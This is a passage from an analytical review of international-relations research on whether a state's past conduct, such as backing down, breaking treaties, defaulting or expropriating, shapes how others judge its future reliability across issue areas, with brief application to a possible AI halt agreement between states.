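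### Past conduct as evidence of interests

The main reply to the current-interests view comes from Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who argue that leaders may work out an opponent's interests from its past conduct. Reputation may therefore matter even when leaders in a crisis discuss only the opponent's interests, though critics treat their silence about its past as evidence that reputation doesn't matter.

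Suppose observers think a state is equally likely to value an island highly or hardly at all. It will fight for the island with probability 0.9 if it values it highly and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the observers start with a 55 percent estimate that it will fight. If the state backs down the first time someone challenges it, the probability that it values the island highly falls from 50 to about 11 percent, and the probability that it will fight next time falls to about 28 percent. Ten years later, officials in a new crisis might say only that the state doesn't care much about the island. A historian who read the minutes would find no mention of the earlier retreat, although it had roughly halved the estimate that the state would fight.

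The example also shows a limit of the reply, since past conduct helps here only while observers are unsure of the state's interests. If a trustworthy spy reports that the state values the island highly, the estimate becomes 90 percent, whatever the state did before.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo add that historians have looked for the influence of past conduct during crises, when they should have looked before them. Before a crisis, a government that is thinking of challenging another has little except past conduct to go on. Once the crisis begins, it can watch the other side's diplomacy and troop movements, which are more informative. Their main example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, argued that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had tended to negotiate over its colonies instead of fighting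 for them, most recently in Rhodesia. A study that began with the invasion would have found that the Argentines said Britain didn't care enough about the islands to fight, but not why they thought so.

If silence about the past is compatible with reputation mattering, the argument could be used to excuse any failure to find evidence. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, give further reasons why reputation's influence might not appear in historical records. Officials rarely write down what everyone in the room already assumes. And a government that expects a retreat to ruin its reputation will usually avoid retreating, so the retreats that historians can study are disproportionately those that did little damage. These are good reasons to distrust a null result, but they aren't evidence that past conduct matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo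 looked for that evidence in a different kind of data.

### What happened to states that backed down

If observers learn from a retreat, a state that has backed down should face more challenges afterwards than similar states, but if the current-interests view is right, it should not. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this in a 2015 statistical study of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001, which range from threats of force and border violations to wars.

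For each ordered pair of states in each year, they asked whether the first state started a dispute with the second. The order matters because a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to repair its image. If they had counted every dispute involving such a state, they would have mistaken its own aggression for other states' contempt.

They gave a state a bad reputation if it yielded in a dispute without using force. They scored this reputation as 1 in the following year and reduced it by 0.1 each year, so it disappeared after a decade. They also accounted for each side's military and economic strength, how democratic the two states were, whether they were neighbours or allies, and whether either was a major power.

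In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's simplest analysis, a state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. States that get into many disputes have more occasions both to yield and to be challenged. Controlling for the number of recent disputes lowered this ratio, but it stayed above two. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found the effect when they compared each pair of states only with itself over time, which removes the influence of any permanent feature of the pair, and when they used a separate data set of international crises.

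Victory had the opposite effect. A state that had not fought and won in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. Yielding had about the same effect whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in power, although Renshon and colleagues found in survey experiments that people judge leaders as well as countries.

Onlookers also seemed to learn, but less. Yielding raised the chance of a challenge by more than 100 percent overall, and by about 60 percent when challenges from the state that had won the original concession were excluded.

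The results on territory bear most directly on whether conduct in one area predicts conduct in another. A state that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so for ten years. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). If the true effect were zero, chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual limit of 5 percent. The data are compatible with a modest spillover between areas, but they clearly suggest that it is much weaker than the effect within the same area.

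The comparison covers only spillover into territorial disputes, so it can't show whether a retreat over territory invites challenges over other issues. The fifteenfold figure may also partly reflect the borders themselves. A state with a badly contested border will have more occasions to yield over it and will face more challenges over it, even if nobody learns anything from its conduct.

All these figures are also multiples of a small risk. If one country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of challenging another in a given year, doubling that risk makes it 2 in 1,000. The effect of yielding was about as large as the difference in risk between a pair of states that includes a full autocracy and a pair of full democracies. Many measures of power and position had larger effects, and geography had a much larger one. So present circumstances predicted disputes better than past conduct, although past conduct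 still added some predictive power. But the study can't show whether present interests predict better than past conduct, because it didn't directly measure how much each state cared about what was in dispute.

### Winning, bluffing and being believed

The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain doubts that these results concern reputation. In War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), she points out that the study measures how disputes ended, not what anyone believed about the states involved. It may show only that states that are good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did control for strength, but their measure is a broad index of population, economy and armed forces. A weakness that the index doesn't capture could both make a state yield and attract new challenges. This explanation fits the general result better than the territorial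 result, since a weak state should attract challenges of every kind after any retreat.

Pfundstein Chamberlain studies American threats meant to make other states change their behaviour. Between 1945 and 2007, the United States always carried out such threats in crises when the target refused to give in. If a record of following through were enough to make threats succeed, targets should have learned to concede, but after the Cold War the threats failed more often than not. Saddam Hussein fully expected an American attack in 2003 and still refused to yield.

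Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo use the same case to argue for reputation. Saddam doubted that the United States would accept the casualties needed to overthrow him, because it had left Lebanon after the 1983 bombing, stopped short of Baghdad in 1991 and withdrawn from Somalia. The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes a state's willingness to start a military action from its willingness to bear the costs of a long one and from its willingness to inflict heavy violence. Saddam thought the United States was very willing to start a military action but not very willing to bear the costs of a long one. He inferred this from past conduct, but only in situations he thought resembled the one he faced.

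He was also wrong, as were the Argentines. The United States overthrew him, and Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falklands. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, the Argentines discovered that the British did not think of the islands as a colony. The Argentines had put the Falklands in the same category as Rhodesia, but the British government did not. In both cases, leaders used past conduct to predict an opponent's behaviour. Their failures don't make such predictions worthless, because leaders who correctly judge that an opponent will fight often leave it alone, and historians then have no crisis to study.

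Similarly, the statistical results show that states which back down attract more challenges, but not that those states back down again, so the challengers may be mistaken. Even if leaders in Berlin and Washington ignored the past, as the current-interests view holds, they might have made better forecasts by considering it.

### From threats to promises

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) reviewed a group of newer books and saw them as an important step toward consensus that reputation matters. The books had begun to specify the conditions under which observers draw conclusions from past conduct. The reviewers also complained that the field had concentrated on resolve, neglected other kinds of reputation, and still couldn't fully explain how observers reach their conclusions. Casler has rejected both the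 "doomsayers" and those who say there is "nothing to see here." However, a contributor to RJISSF's *Roundtable 14 12*, on a book about leaders' reputations, described the debate between supporters and sceptics as unresolved.

This research concentrates on resolve, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it to judge a treaty partner. Press's main Cold War finding concerns threats that the Soviet Union did not carry out. The Soviet Union broke no promise to the West by failing to act on them, and a government that bluffs constantly can still keep every treaty it signs.

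A single act can improve a state's reputation for resolve while destroying its reputation for reliability. At Munich in September 1938, Hitler settled for the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia and said that he had no further territorial demands in Europe. In March 1939 his army occupied Prague. The occupation showed resolve, but it also showed that he wanted far more than he had admitted and that a signed agreement wouldn't hold him back. About two weeks later Britain promised to defend Poland. Press's research on this period concerns German leaders' views of Britain and France. British leaders' views of Germany are more relevant to trust in agreements, and past conduct clearly mattered there because it changed their estimate of what Hitler wanted.

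When a state yields in a dispute, observers usually learn that it cared less about the stake than they had thought, whereas when it breaks an agreement, they may learn that it cared more about whatever the agreement prohibited. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument that past conduct reveals interests therefore applies to promises as well, but it gives little support to the idea of a general reputation. A government that breaks a trade agreement to protect its steel industry reveals how much it values steel, but very little about how much it values its lead in AI. The breach would be more informative if it were a sign of the general impatience that Guzman described.

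American policy toward Syria shows how separate the two traits can be. After the sarin attack of August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stockpile. Harvey and Mitton attribute this to the credibility of the threat, and argue that Syria's leaders had learned from earlier American action in places such as Iraq. They also reported that Syria was continuing to comply, but in 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that Syria's air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. American resolve may well explain why Syria signed, but it did not guarantee that Syria would keep its word once the immediate threat had passed.

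Some promises, such as a promise to defend an ally, can be kept only if a state is willing to fight, so evidence about its resolve is also evidence about its reliability. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research finding that states that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms. Crescenzi likewise finds that a reputation for reliability makes later cooperation more likely. These findings are more relevant to treaties than anything about Berlin or the Falklands. But the alliance research compares past alliances with new ones, so it doesn't show that a state's conduct as an ally affects anyone's trust in its promises about trade or weapons.

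An AI halt agreement would call for both traits. Each side would promise to hold back, and might also threaten to respond if the other cheated. China's record in territorial disputes, or America's record of carrying out threats, could help a partner judge whether the threat to respond was serious. These records would be much less useful for predicting whether either country would hold back when it could cheat in secret and thought it could gain a decisive lead.

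Mercer's psychological theory also has an implication for treaties, although he didn't test it on them. Governments want their partners to comply, so if they attribute conduct they like to circumstances and conduct they dislike to character, they will see each breach as typical of the partner and each year of compliance as a matter of convenience. A state would then easily acquire a reputation for breaking promises but struggle to acquire one for keeping them. Two rivals with equally mixed records could each sincerely believe that the other is the one that cheats.

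The current-interests view avoids that bias because it focuses on what a state would gain by cheating now, how likely its partners are to notice and what they could do about it. But the leaders Press studied had to predict what an opponent would do within days or months, whereas a treaty may have to last for decades. Press found that Soviet credibility changed a great deal between 1958 and 1962. If credibility follows power and interests that closely, a promise that both sides have good reason to keep when they sign it could become unbelievable within four years, even if neither breaks an agreement in that time.

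## Do observers carry distrust from one area to another?

Research on threats can't settle whether distrust spreads from one subject to another, because a state that backs down in a crisis usually breaks no promise. The most direct test is a pair of survey experiments from autumn 2016, in which 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans read an invented story. In it, South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States and promised not to mistreat prisoners of war, and an independent organisation was monitoring how it treated them. What happened next varied at random between readers.

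### A broken promise about prisoners

Some readers learned that South Korea had kept the treaty when it captured North Korean special forces who had crossed the border, and others that it had violated the treaty. All then read that the two countries were considering a new agreement, which independent monitors would also check. Americans said how likely they thought South Korea was to comply with the new agreement, which measures first-order beliefs. South Koreans estimated how likely Americans would think this was, which measures second-order beliefs.

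The new agreement came in three versions. One again covered prisoners of war. Another would protect historical artifacts and monuments in wartime, a separate issue within the laws of war. The third would stop South Korea from imposing certain tariffs on American exports.

Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, which the researcher converted to percentage points. When the new treaty was about artifacts, Americans who had read of a breach rated South Korea's chance of complying 23.3 points lower than those who had read of compliance. Americans who had read of the breach rated that chance 4.7 points higher for the artifacts treaty than for the new prisoner treaty, and 10.0 points higher for the tariff treaty than for the artifacts treaty.

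South Koreans expected Americans to distinguish less between issue areas. "We already lost their trust," one of them wrote. They thought a breach would lower American trust on artifacts by 12.6 points, and that Americans would trust South Korea 5.9 points more on artifacts than on prisoners. But their predictions of trust on tariffs and artifacts differed by only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

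The table gives each group's average relative to people who read of a breach and then of a new prisoner treaty.

| What respondents read | Americans' expectation of compliance | South Koreans' guess about Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Breach, then prisoner treaty | 0 | 0 |
| Breach, then artifacts treaty | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| Breach, then tariff treaty | +14.7 | about the same as for artifacts |
| Compliance, then artifacts treaty | +28.0 | +18.5 |
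| Compliance, then tariff treaty | no such group | no such group |

### The missing group

We can't conclude from the American column that distrust fades as the subject changes, mainly because the last row is empty. Nobody read that South Korea had kept the prisoner treaty and then answered a question about tariffs, so we don't know how much Americans would have trusted South Korea on tariffs without the breach.

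If Americans who had read of compliance would have rated South Korea 10 points higher on tariffs than on artifacts, perhaps because a tariff is hard to hide, then the breach lowered its rating by 23.3 points on both treaties, and distrust carried over to trade in full. If they would have rated it equally on both, the breach lowered its tariff rating by 13.3 points, a little over half the drop on artifacts. For the breach to have done no damage on tariffs, they would have had to rate South Korea 13.3 points lower on tariffs than on artifacts.

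The results are compatible with all three possibilities. The researcher concluded that a reputation for breaking promises doesn't easily carry over from one area to another. But if people started with roughly equal trust on both subjects, a report of tortured prisoners considerably reduced their trust in South Korea on trade.

The study also had no group that read nothing about South Korea's past conduct. The 23.3-point gap is between people who read about a breach and people who read about compliance, so part of it may be a reward for compliance rather than a penalty for the breach.

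The researcher knew starting expectations might differ, and asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words. Americans who had read of the breach tended to write that the old and new treaties were separate matters, rather than that some treaties are easier to keep than others. One expected South Korea to honour the new deal because its treatment of North Korean prisoners was "unrelated". These explanations are some evidence that distrust did fade, but people don't always know why they gave an answer, and we can't tell from the explanations how much of the 10-point difference was there from the start.

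The contrast between the two countries has a similar weakness, because only Americans reported their own beliefs and only South Koreans guessed at someone else's. South Koreans might be readier to generalise from one promise to another even when reporting their own beliefs. They also depend on the United States for their defence, which gives them more reason to fear that it will lose patience with them.

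### Allies, rivals and excuses

South Korea is a US ally, so Americans may have been inclined to excuse it. A later experiment suggests that they are harder on a rival. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from China's earlier commitment to peaceful development or Japan's earlier commitment to military restraint.

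The extra information about broken commitments reduced the share of Americans who thought they would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the reduction was 5 points, which just missed statistical significance. Everyone had read about a build-up, so dislike of Chinese weapons can't explain the 18-point drop. But the extra information had no clear effect on how willing Americans were to work with the Chinese government. Apparently, people can trust a rival's word less and still be willing to work with that rival.

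The question in that experiment was about future commitments in general, so it can't show whether distrust of China, besides being stronger than distrust of an ally, also extends to more issues. If it does, the American answers about South Korea would understate how far distrust spreads after a Chinese breach. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on prisoners, artifacts and tariffs with a rival, which would be the obvious way to find out.

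The experiment with the South Korean story may also exaggerate the harm that a breach does, because the government in it offers no defence after a neutral organisation reports the violation. Real governments usually defend themselves. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, tested how such defences affect domestic opinion when a government is accused of breaking the rules on torture, trade or chemical weapons. Affirming a commitment to the rules, shifting the blame and attacking the rules themselves each reduced the damage to the government's image, though none removed it entirely. Foreigners are probably harder to win over than a government's own supporters, but a defence may still reduce the harm abroad.

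### After the fall of Kabul

The United States completed its withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021. Mike Pompeo, a former secretary of state, warned that it would harm American credibility with friends and allies. Several scholars replied that allies would see Afghanistan as a special case.

Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, used Gallup polls that were already under way in 24 countries when Kabul fell. They compared the answers of people interviewed in the 30 days before with those from the 30 days after, 17,258 people in all. Approval of American leadership fell by 4.7 percentage points, after allowing for existing trends and for differences between countries and respondents. For comparison, approval had risen by 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump. Approval of Russian and Chinese leadership didn't change noticeably.

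Gallup asked people whether they approved of American leaders' job performance. Someone could think the evacuation of Kabul was a disgrace and still expect the United States to defend Japan. The 24 countries did not include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, where American protection matters most. So Myrick and Marble have good evidence that a failure in one country hurts a great power's image in many others, but their data can't show whether anyone became more likely to expect broken promises.

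In another set of experiments, researchers asked Americans, South Koreans and Chinese directly about American security commitments in East Asia, after reminding some of them of the withdrawal. Americans tended to think that it would hurt their country's credibility in the region. South Koreans and Chinese who received the reminder did not lose confidence in American commitments, and they became *more* confident when they also read that the United States might now be able to concentrate more forces in East Asia. Myrick and Marble regard this as the most direct evidence that the withdrawal may even have improved perceptions of American reliability. The article *Inconsequential setback* (2024) likewise calls the withdrawal's impact on Chinese assessments of American credibility "elusive".

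Respondents in East Asia seem to have treated the withdrawal as a change of priorities, like the election of Brewster's Green Party. The case is an imperfect match for treaties on different subjects, since both commitments were military and the United States had no formal alliance with Afghanistan. But it is a clear example of people who knew the United States had abandoned one partner and didn't conclude that the next was in danger.

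Like the South Koreans in 2016, the Americans in these experiments expected foreigners to draw broader conclusions from their country's conduct than foreigners actually did. This makes it less likely that the 2016 result was due to something peculiar about South Koreans, because they were the foreigners in the Afghanistan experiments and judged the two commitments separately. Press and Mercer found that leaders also overestimate how broadly foreigners judge their country's conduct. If leaders do the same with treaties, governments have a stronger motive to keep their promises than their partners' real opinions would give them.

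### Choices with similar costs

In August 1981 President Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers. His national security adviser, Richard Allen, called it Reagan's first foreign policy decision, and an aide to the Speaker of the House later reported that Soviet officials had been impressed. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus 2022) uses the episode to introduce a theory of when foreigners draw conclusions from choices unrelated to foreign policy. The paper studies resolve, so its results don't apply directly to treaties, but its theory is unusually explicit about why an inference should carry over from one field to another.

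They think it depends on two things. The costs of the domestic choice must resemble the costs of war. A ruler who has protesters shot is willing to accept deaths to get his way, and may be willing to accept them in a war too. The choice must also matter much more to the leader than foreign policy does. In a minor international crisis, a leader who hates war may fight anyway to look tough next time, so fighting reveals little. A leader who faces a revolution is too busy trying to stay in power to think about impressing foreign governments, so he is more likely to reveal his true character.

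Goldfien and colleagues tested this with a conjoint experiment. Respondents read descriptions of a leader whose details varied independently and at random, so that the researchers could separate the effect of each detail. Respondents then estimated how likely the leader was to stand firm in an international crisis. Whether the leader had violently suppressed protests affected these estimates about as much as whether the leader had fought in an earlier crisis. Staging a coup and bargaining hard over health care also affected them. In a second experiment the general pattern held, but no single domestic choice affected the estimates as much as an earlier crisis did.

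The first condition resembles Downs and Jones's argument about shocks. Both depend on whether two situations put similar pressure on the state, not on whether they belong to the same issue area. Health care and war are very different subjects, yet people still thought one was slightly informative about the other.

The second condition gives another reason, besides Guzman's, to discount promises that are easy to keep, although Goldfien and colleagues didn't test it on treaties. A government that wants to look trustworthy can keep many such promises while it waits for a promise that is worth breaking.

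### How alliance partners respond

A survey respondent risks nothing by distrusting a country. Governments have much more at stake when they choose allies, so their choices may be better evidence of what they believe.

Gibler, in *The Costs of Reneging* (2008), studied alliances because studies of crises had found little support for the idea that reputation matters. He found that leaders who had honoured past alliances were more likely to find new partners. He attached reputation to individual leaders, so a country no longer had a bad record once the leader who broke an alliance left office. Crescenzi and colleagues, in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), argue that governments weigh a potential ally's reputation along with more immediate concerns. They attached reputation to the state and allowed it to fade with time, and they also found that past violations affected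 a state's chances of forming new alliances.

Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, objected that Gibler's models ignored how power and democracy might change the effect of a bad record. The point about power seems important because a weak country that abandons its allies may have nothing to offer new ones, while a great power with the same record might still be worth having as an ally.

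Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), use a comparison with investment to explain why a state might ally with an unreliable partner. An investor can limit the danger of a risky bond by owning many other assets. Similarly, a government can include an unreliable ally in a large alliance, where the other members can still help if that ally doesn't.

Narang and LeVeck counted 71 violations of bilateral alliances between 1919 and 1989 and looked at the alliances that states joined up to 2001. With each past violation by a state, its new alliances were about 4 percent more likely to be multilateral instead of bilateral. States with unreliable partners also signed more bilateral alliances, apparently as insurance. Narang and LeVeck also summarise related research by Mattes, which found that states that allied with previous violators wrote more precise treaties,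 linked them to other issues and set up more joint military institutions. So a bad record seems to affect both a state's chances of getting an agreement and the kind of agreement it can get.

Narang and LeVeck also found that the less reliable members of an alliance tended to be militarily stronger. They think that strength compensates the other members for the extra risk, as a higher interest rate compensates the buyer of a junk bond. Strong states may instead break more promises because they can get away with it, which would produce the same correlation.

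The count of violations includes cases in which a state openly declared an alliance over or broke off diplomatic relations, so it mixes secret or flagrant breaches with announced exits. Some states with no violations may also never have had their loyalty tested. Narang and LeVeck try to reduce this problem by controlling for how active and powerful each state was.

Governments also seem to consider the circumstances of a violation. LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue in *How International Reputation Matters* that a violation is informative only if a reliable ally would have behaved differently, so governments should give less weight to violations in "harder times". They score Malta and Mali as each having violated one alliance, but predict in their appendix that Malta's reputation will suffer more. This is close to Guzman's idea that a state reveals most about itself when it breaks a promise for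 a small gain.

### When a state leaves a treaty

The alliance studies compare one military promise with another, but Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) compares different issue areas. Using the United Nations register of treaties, he collected 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. States left these treaties 572 times while others stayed in. One departure often prompts another, so Schmidt focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

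Schmidt measured a state's cooperation with the departing state by counting the treaties it ratified each year to which the departing state already belonged. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so its score for that year is four. Schmidt then compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members before and after each departure. He chose non-members that resembled the members in their trade and past cooperation with the departing state, their power and their form of government. If both groups had changed their behaviour equally, the cause would probably have been something other than membership of the treaty.

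Schmidt estimates that over the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it, relative to the comparison group. An average treaty has about 25 members, which would normally have produced about 368 such ratifications in that time, so the estimate implies 29 fewer. To check whether relations had already been deteriorating, he repeated the analysis as if each state had left two years earlier, and found no decline before the real departure.

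Schmidt looked for spillover by dividing the treaties into two groups. Leaving a security or economic agreement usually harms the other members directly, while the harm from leaving an environmental or human rights agreement is smaller or more widely shared. Departures from security and economic agreements reduced cooperation in all four areas. Departures from environmental and human rights agreements mainly reduced cooperation on those two issues. Their effect on economic and security treaties was weaker, and members had started to pull back before the departure.

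As far as Schmidt knows, this is the first statistical evidence that ending a commitment in one area affects cooperation in others. It is much better evidence about economics than about security, because 121 of the 222 departures were from economic treaties and only 9 were from security treaties. Some treaties belonged to both of his groups, and the spillover was weaker when he left them out.

The comparison group makes the result harder to explain by distrust. Departures are public, so outsiders had the same chance to learn about them as members did. If a departure showed that a state was less likely to keep its commitments, outsiders should have become more cautious too, but on average their behaviour didn't change.

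Schmidt's explanation is that leaving a treaty damages relations with the remaining members. In 1966, when President de Gaulle withdrew France from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces, he told the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops had to leave France. Rusk asked whether that included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. President Johnson had ordered his officials to avoid reprisals, but senior Americans and West Germans still tried to punish France in later negotiations. The Soviet ambassador, however, said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France, apparently without worrying that France might leave that treaty too.

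A narrower kind of distrust could still explain some of the decline. Members may have learned how the departing state treats them in particular, which outsiders had no reason to apply to themselves. This would fit the theory of Downs and Jones, who expected states to treat their more valuable partners better. Schmidt's measure can't separate this distrust from anger. But ratifying a convention that already has dozens of members requires very little trust in any one of them, so a drop in ratifications may have more to do with anger at a state than with expecting it to cheat.

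These withdrawals were generally not breaches, since the timing of all but two of the 222 was consistent with the treaty's own withdrawal rules. The data don't include states that stop complying but never formally leave. Outsiders might react as strongly as members to a government caught cheating in secret, since it could be deceiving them too.

### Beliefs nobody can check

The South Korea described in the surveys never had a chance to keep or break its tariff treaty, so nobody can know whether the Americans judged it correctly. Distrust between real governments can go uncorrected for a similar reason. If a state refuses an alliance with a past violator, it never learns whether the violator would have honoured the alliance. When partners add monitoring or bring in other allies, and the violator then behaves well, they may credit their precautions and keep their low opinion of it.

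The only beliefs in this research that could be checked against the facts were beliefs about other people's opinions. South Koreans in 2016 and Americans after the withdrawal from Afghanistan both seem to have misjudged those opinions. Governments may predict each other's conduct better than the public predicts foreign opinion, but the only way to find out is to examine how states behave after breaking agreements.

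## Do states that break one kind of promise break other kinds?

Almost every government has promised foreign lenders that it will repay their loans, and promised the foreign owners of mines, factories and power stations that it won't take their property. A government breaks the first promise by defaulting and the second by expropriating, which means seizing the property or forcing the owners to give it up.

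This is a good test of whether states that break one kind of promise tend to break another, because many countries have had the chance to break both and researchers can usually date each breach to a year. The promises are to private investors, not other states, so the results may not hold for treaties. But both promises concern foreign money, so if breaches of the two don't go together, it would be surprising to find a link between issues as different as trade and missiles.

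### Why a general reputation implies breaking both at once

Suppose a government's reputation is worth 12 to it, a default would save it 8, and seizing foreign companies would bring in 5. If it has one general reputation, neither breach alone is worth losing it. But the two together bring in 13, and the government can lose its reputation only once, so it should do both at once. If it has separate reputations with lenders and owners, each worth 6, it should default but not seize the companies.

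Tomz and Wright model this formally in *Sovereign Theft* (2008). A country raises money abroad by selling shares in a project and by borrowing. Luck then determines how much the project produces, and the government decides whether to repay the loan and whether to take the shareholders' part. For keeping its promises, it earns a "prize" that stands for future investment, trade and good diplomatic relations.

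They represented a general reputation by setting the prize for keeping only one promise at a sixth of the prize for keeping both. A government therefore loses five sixths of the prize with its first breach and only the remaining sixth with its second. With these prizes, defaults and expropriations almost always happened together in their simulations. When each promise had its own prize and the two prizes were added together, a government could break one promise and still have good reason to keep the other.

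The model also shows why a government with separate reputations might break the two promises at different times. Loan payments are fixed, so they are hardest to bear in a recession, when foreign owners' profits shrink and leave less to seize. A government that can tolerate some risk is therefore most tempted to default in a recession and to expropriate in a boom. Only a very risk-averse government would seize foreign companies out of desperation in a recession.

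### Alternating waves

Tomz and Wright compared these predictions with the record from 1929 to 2004. They counted a default when a government failed to make a payment to private lenders by the end of the grace period, or made them accept worse terms. They counted nationalisations, forced sales, government takeovers of management and forced contract changes as expropriations, even when the government paid compensation. Some of the cases may therefore have been lawful.

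Defaults were most common during the 1930s Depression and the 1980s debt crisis. Expropriations peaked in the 1970s, with smaller surges in the 1960s and at the end of the period. Tomz and Wright conclude that these alternating waves seem inconsistent with the idea that cheating one kind of investor ruins a government's relations with the others.

The waves of seizures and defaults are weaker evidence than they seem, because the opportunities for each alternated too. Direct investment made up a larger share of the foreign money in developing countries in the 1970s, when governments seized so much of it. Loans then took its place, and governments defaulted on them in the 1980s. Tomz and Wright partly allow for this by also reporting what share of the countries with something to seize or default on did so in each wave, but this measure counts a country with one foreign-owned mine the same as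 a country with hundreds.

Global totals also can't show whether the governments that defaulted in the 1980s were the ones that had expropriated in the 1970s. That requires tracking individual countries.

### The same countries in different years

Tomz and Wright classify 162 countries by whether they defaulted or expropriated at any time between 1929 and 2004. Of the 95 that defaulted, 60 (63 percent) also expropriated. Of the 67 that never defaulted, 14 (21 percent) expropriated. If the two kinds of breach were unrelated, a link this strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

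The link between default and expropriation is just as strong without the 22 states on the lists that gained or regained independence around 1990 or took their present form then. Among the remaining countries, 70 percent of defaulters expropriated, compared with 24 percent of the others. The newer states could have accounted for some of the link, because a dozen of them, such as Estonia and Uzbekistan, are among the 53 countries that did neither, and they had little time to do either.

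Tomz and Wright call their data preliminary, and some of the gaps probably make the link between default and expropriation look weaker than it was. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Bulgaria all nationalised foreign companies after the Second World War, but they appear among the countries that defaulted and never expropriated.

Eden, Kraay and Qian (2012), in *Sovereign defaults and expropriations*, studied developing countries since the 1970s. They found that defaults and expropriations tended to occur in the same countries over the long run but were uncorrelated in the short run, so a recent default did little to predict an expropriation.

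Their counts appear in the *WIPR Report 2012* (2012) from the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the part of the World Bank that insures foreign investors against political risk. The counts cover 191 countries from 1970 to 2004, first by country and then by "country-year" (one country in one year).

| | Countries | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75 | 4,967 |
| Default only | 20 | 113 |
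| Expropriation only | 34 | 275 |
| Both | 62 | 5 |
| Share with an expropriation, where there was a default | 76% | 4% |
| Share with an expropriation, where there was no default | 31% | 5% |

MIGA emphasises that a country defaulted and carried out an expropriation in the same year only five times. Both events are rare, so we would expect about six such cases if they were unrelated. The figures therefore show only that a default in a given year made an expropriation in that year neither more nor less likely, not that governments avoid doing both at once.

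The correlation is 0.44 across countries and almost exactly 0 across country-years, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because another table in the same report counts 78 countries that expropriated instead of 96. But the pattern across countries closely matches the one in Tomz and Wright's longer record.

### How both findings can be true

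In a hypothetical group of 200 countries followed for 35 years, half are fragile. Each fragile country has a 4 percent chance of defaulting each year and a separate 4 percent chance of expropriating. The other half are sturdy, and for them each chance is 0.5 percent. Within any one country, a default has no effect on the chance of an expropriation.

In an invented example with numbers close to the real ones, about 66 percent of the countries that default also expropriate at some point, compared with about 29 percent of those that never default. Yet a country does both in the same year in only about six of 7,000 country-years. A country's lasting traits determine how often it breaks promises, while temporary pressures determine which promise it breaks and when.

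The default is therefore a useful warning of expropriation only to someone who doesn't already know that the country is fragile.

The evidence that weak institutions are the lasting trait is mixed. Eden and colleagues found that defaults were more likely in countries with weak policies, and after debts had grown quickly and the economy had slowed. They found no systematic relationship between expropriations and the quality of policy, growth or the amount of foreign investment, though expropriations were less likely under right-wing governments. MIGA reports that countries with low World Bank policy scores expropriated more often, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other factors.

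So it isn't clear what the countries that did both had in common. About half of their expropriations took place in Africa and a third in Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of these countries were poor, depended on exports of raw materials or had only recently become independent. Any of those conditions could tempt a government to do both for decades without making it unusually willing to break its word. This would fit Downs and Jones's theory, since the effects of shared pressures that last for 30 years can look much like a fixed trait of the country.

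### Records within one kind of promise

A state that has broken one kind of promise doesn't always break the same kind again. Of the 78 countries that MIGA's figures list as having expropriated, about 70 percent did so more than once, and each past expropriation made another more likely. MIGA suggests that these governments had less to lose because they had already lost their reputations. But the same pattern would appear if the same temptation led a government to seize its oil industry and later its power stations.

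By contrast, more than 90 percent of the countries that defaulted on their debts between 1970 and 2004 did so only once or twice, and a country that had defaulted in the past five years was less likely than others to default. A government that has just defaulted usually has to build up new debts before it can default again.

Over longer periods, lenders do treat past defaulters as greater risks and seem to judge the risk fairly well. In *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (2013), Tomz and Wright report that in 1872 lenders charged past defaulters and first-time borrowers more than 8 percent interest, and countries with good records about 5.5 percent. If lenders had exaggerated the danger, they should have earned unusually high returns on risky governments' debt. A study of lending between 1850 and 1983 found no sign that they did, so the extra interest roughly covered the extra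 losses.

Investors may be less accurate when they use one broken promise to predict another. MIGA surveyed multinational companies in 2012, during the euro-zone debt crisis. More than half said events such as a government default would increase the risk of expropriation, and 24 percent expected a major increase. In the historical data, the risk of expropriation did not rise in years of default. MIGA points out that the companies may have been thinking of the long run. If so, they were right about which countries were dangerous and wrong only about the timing.

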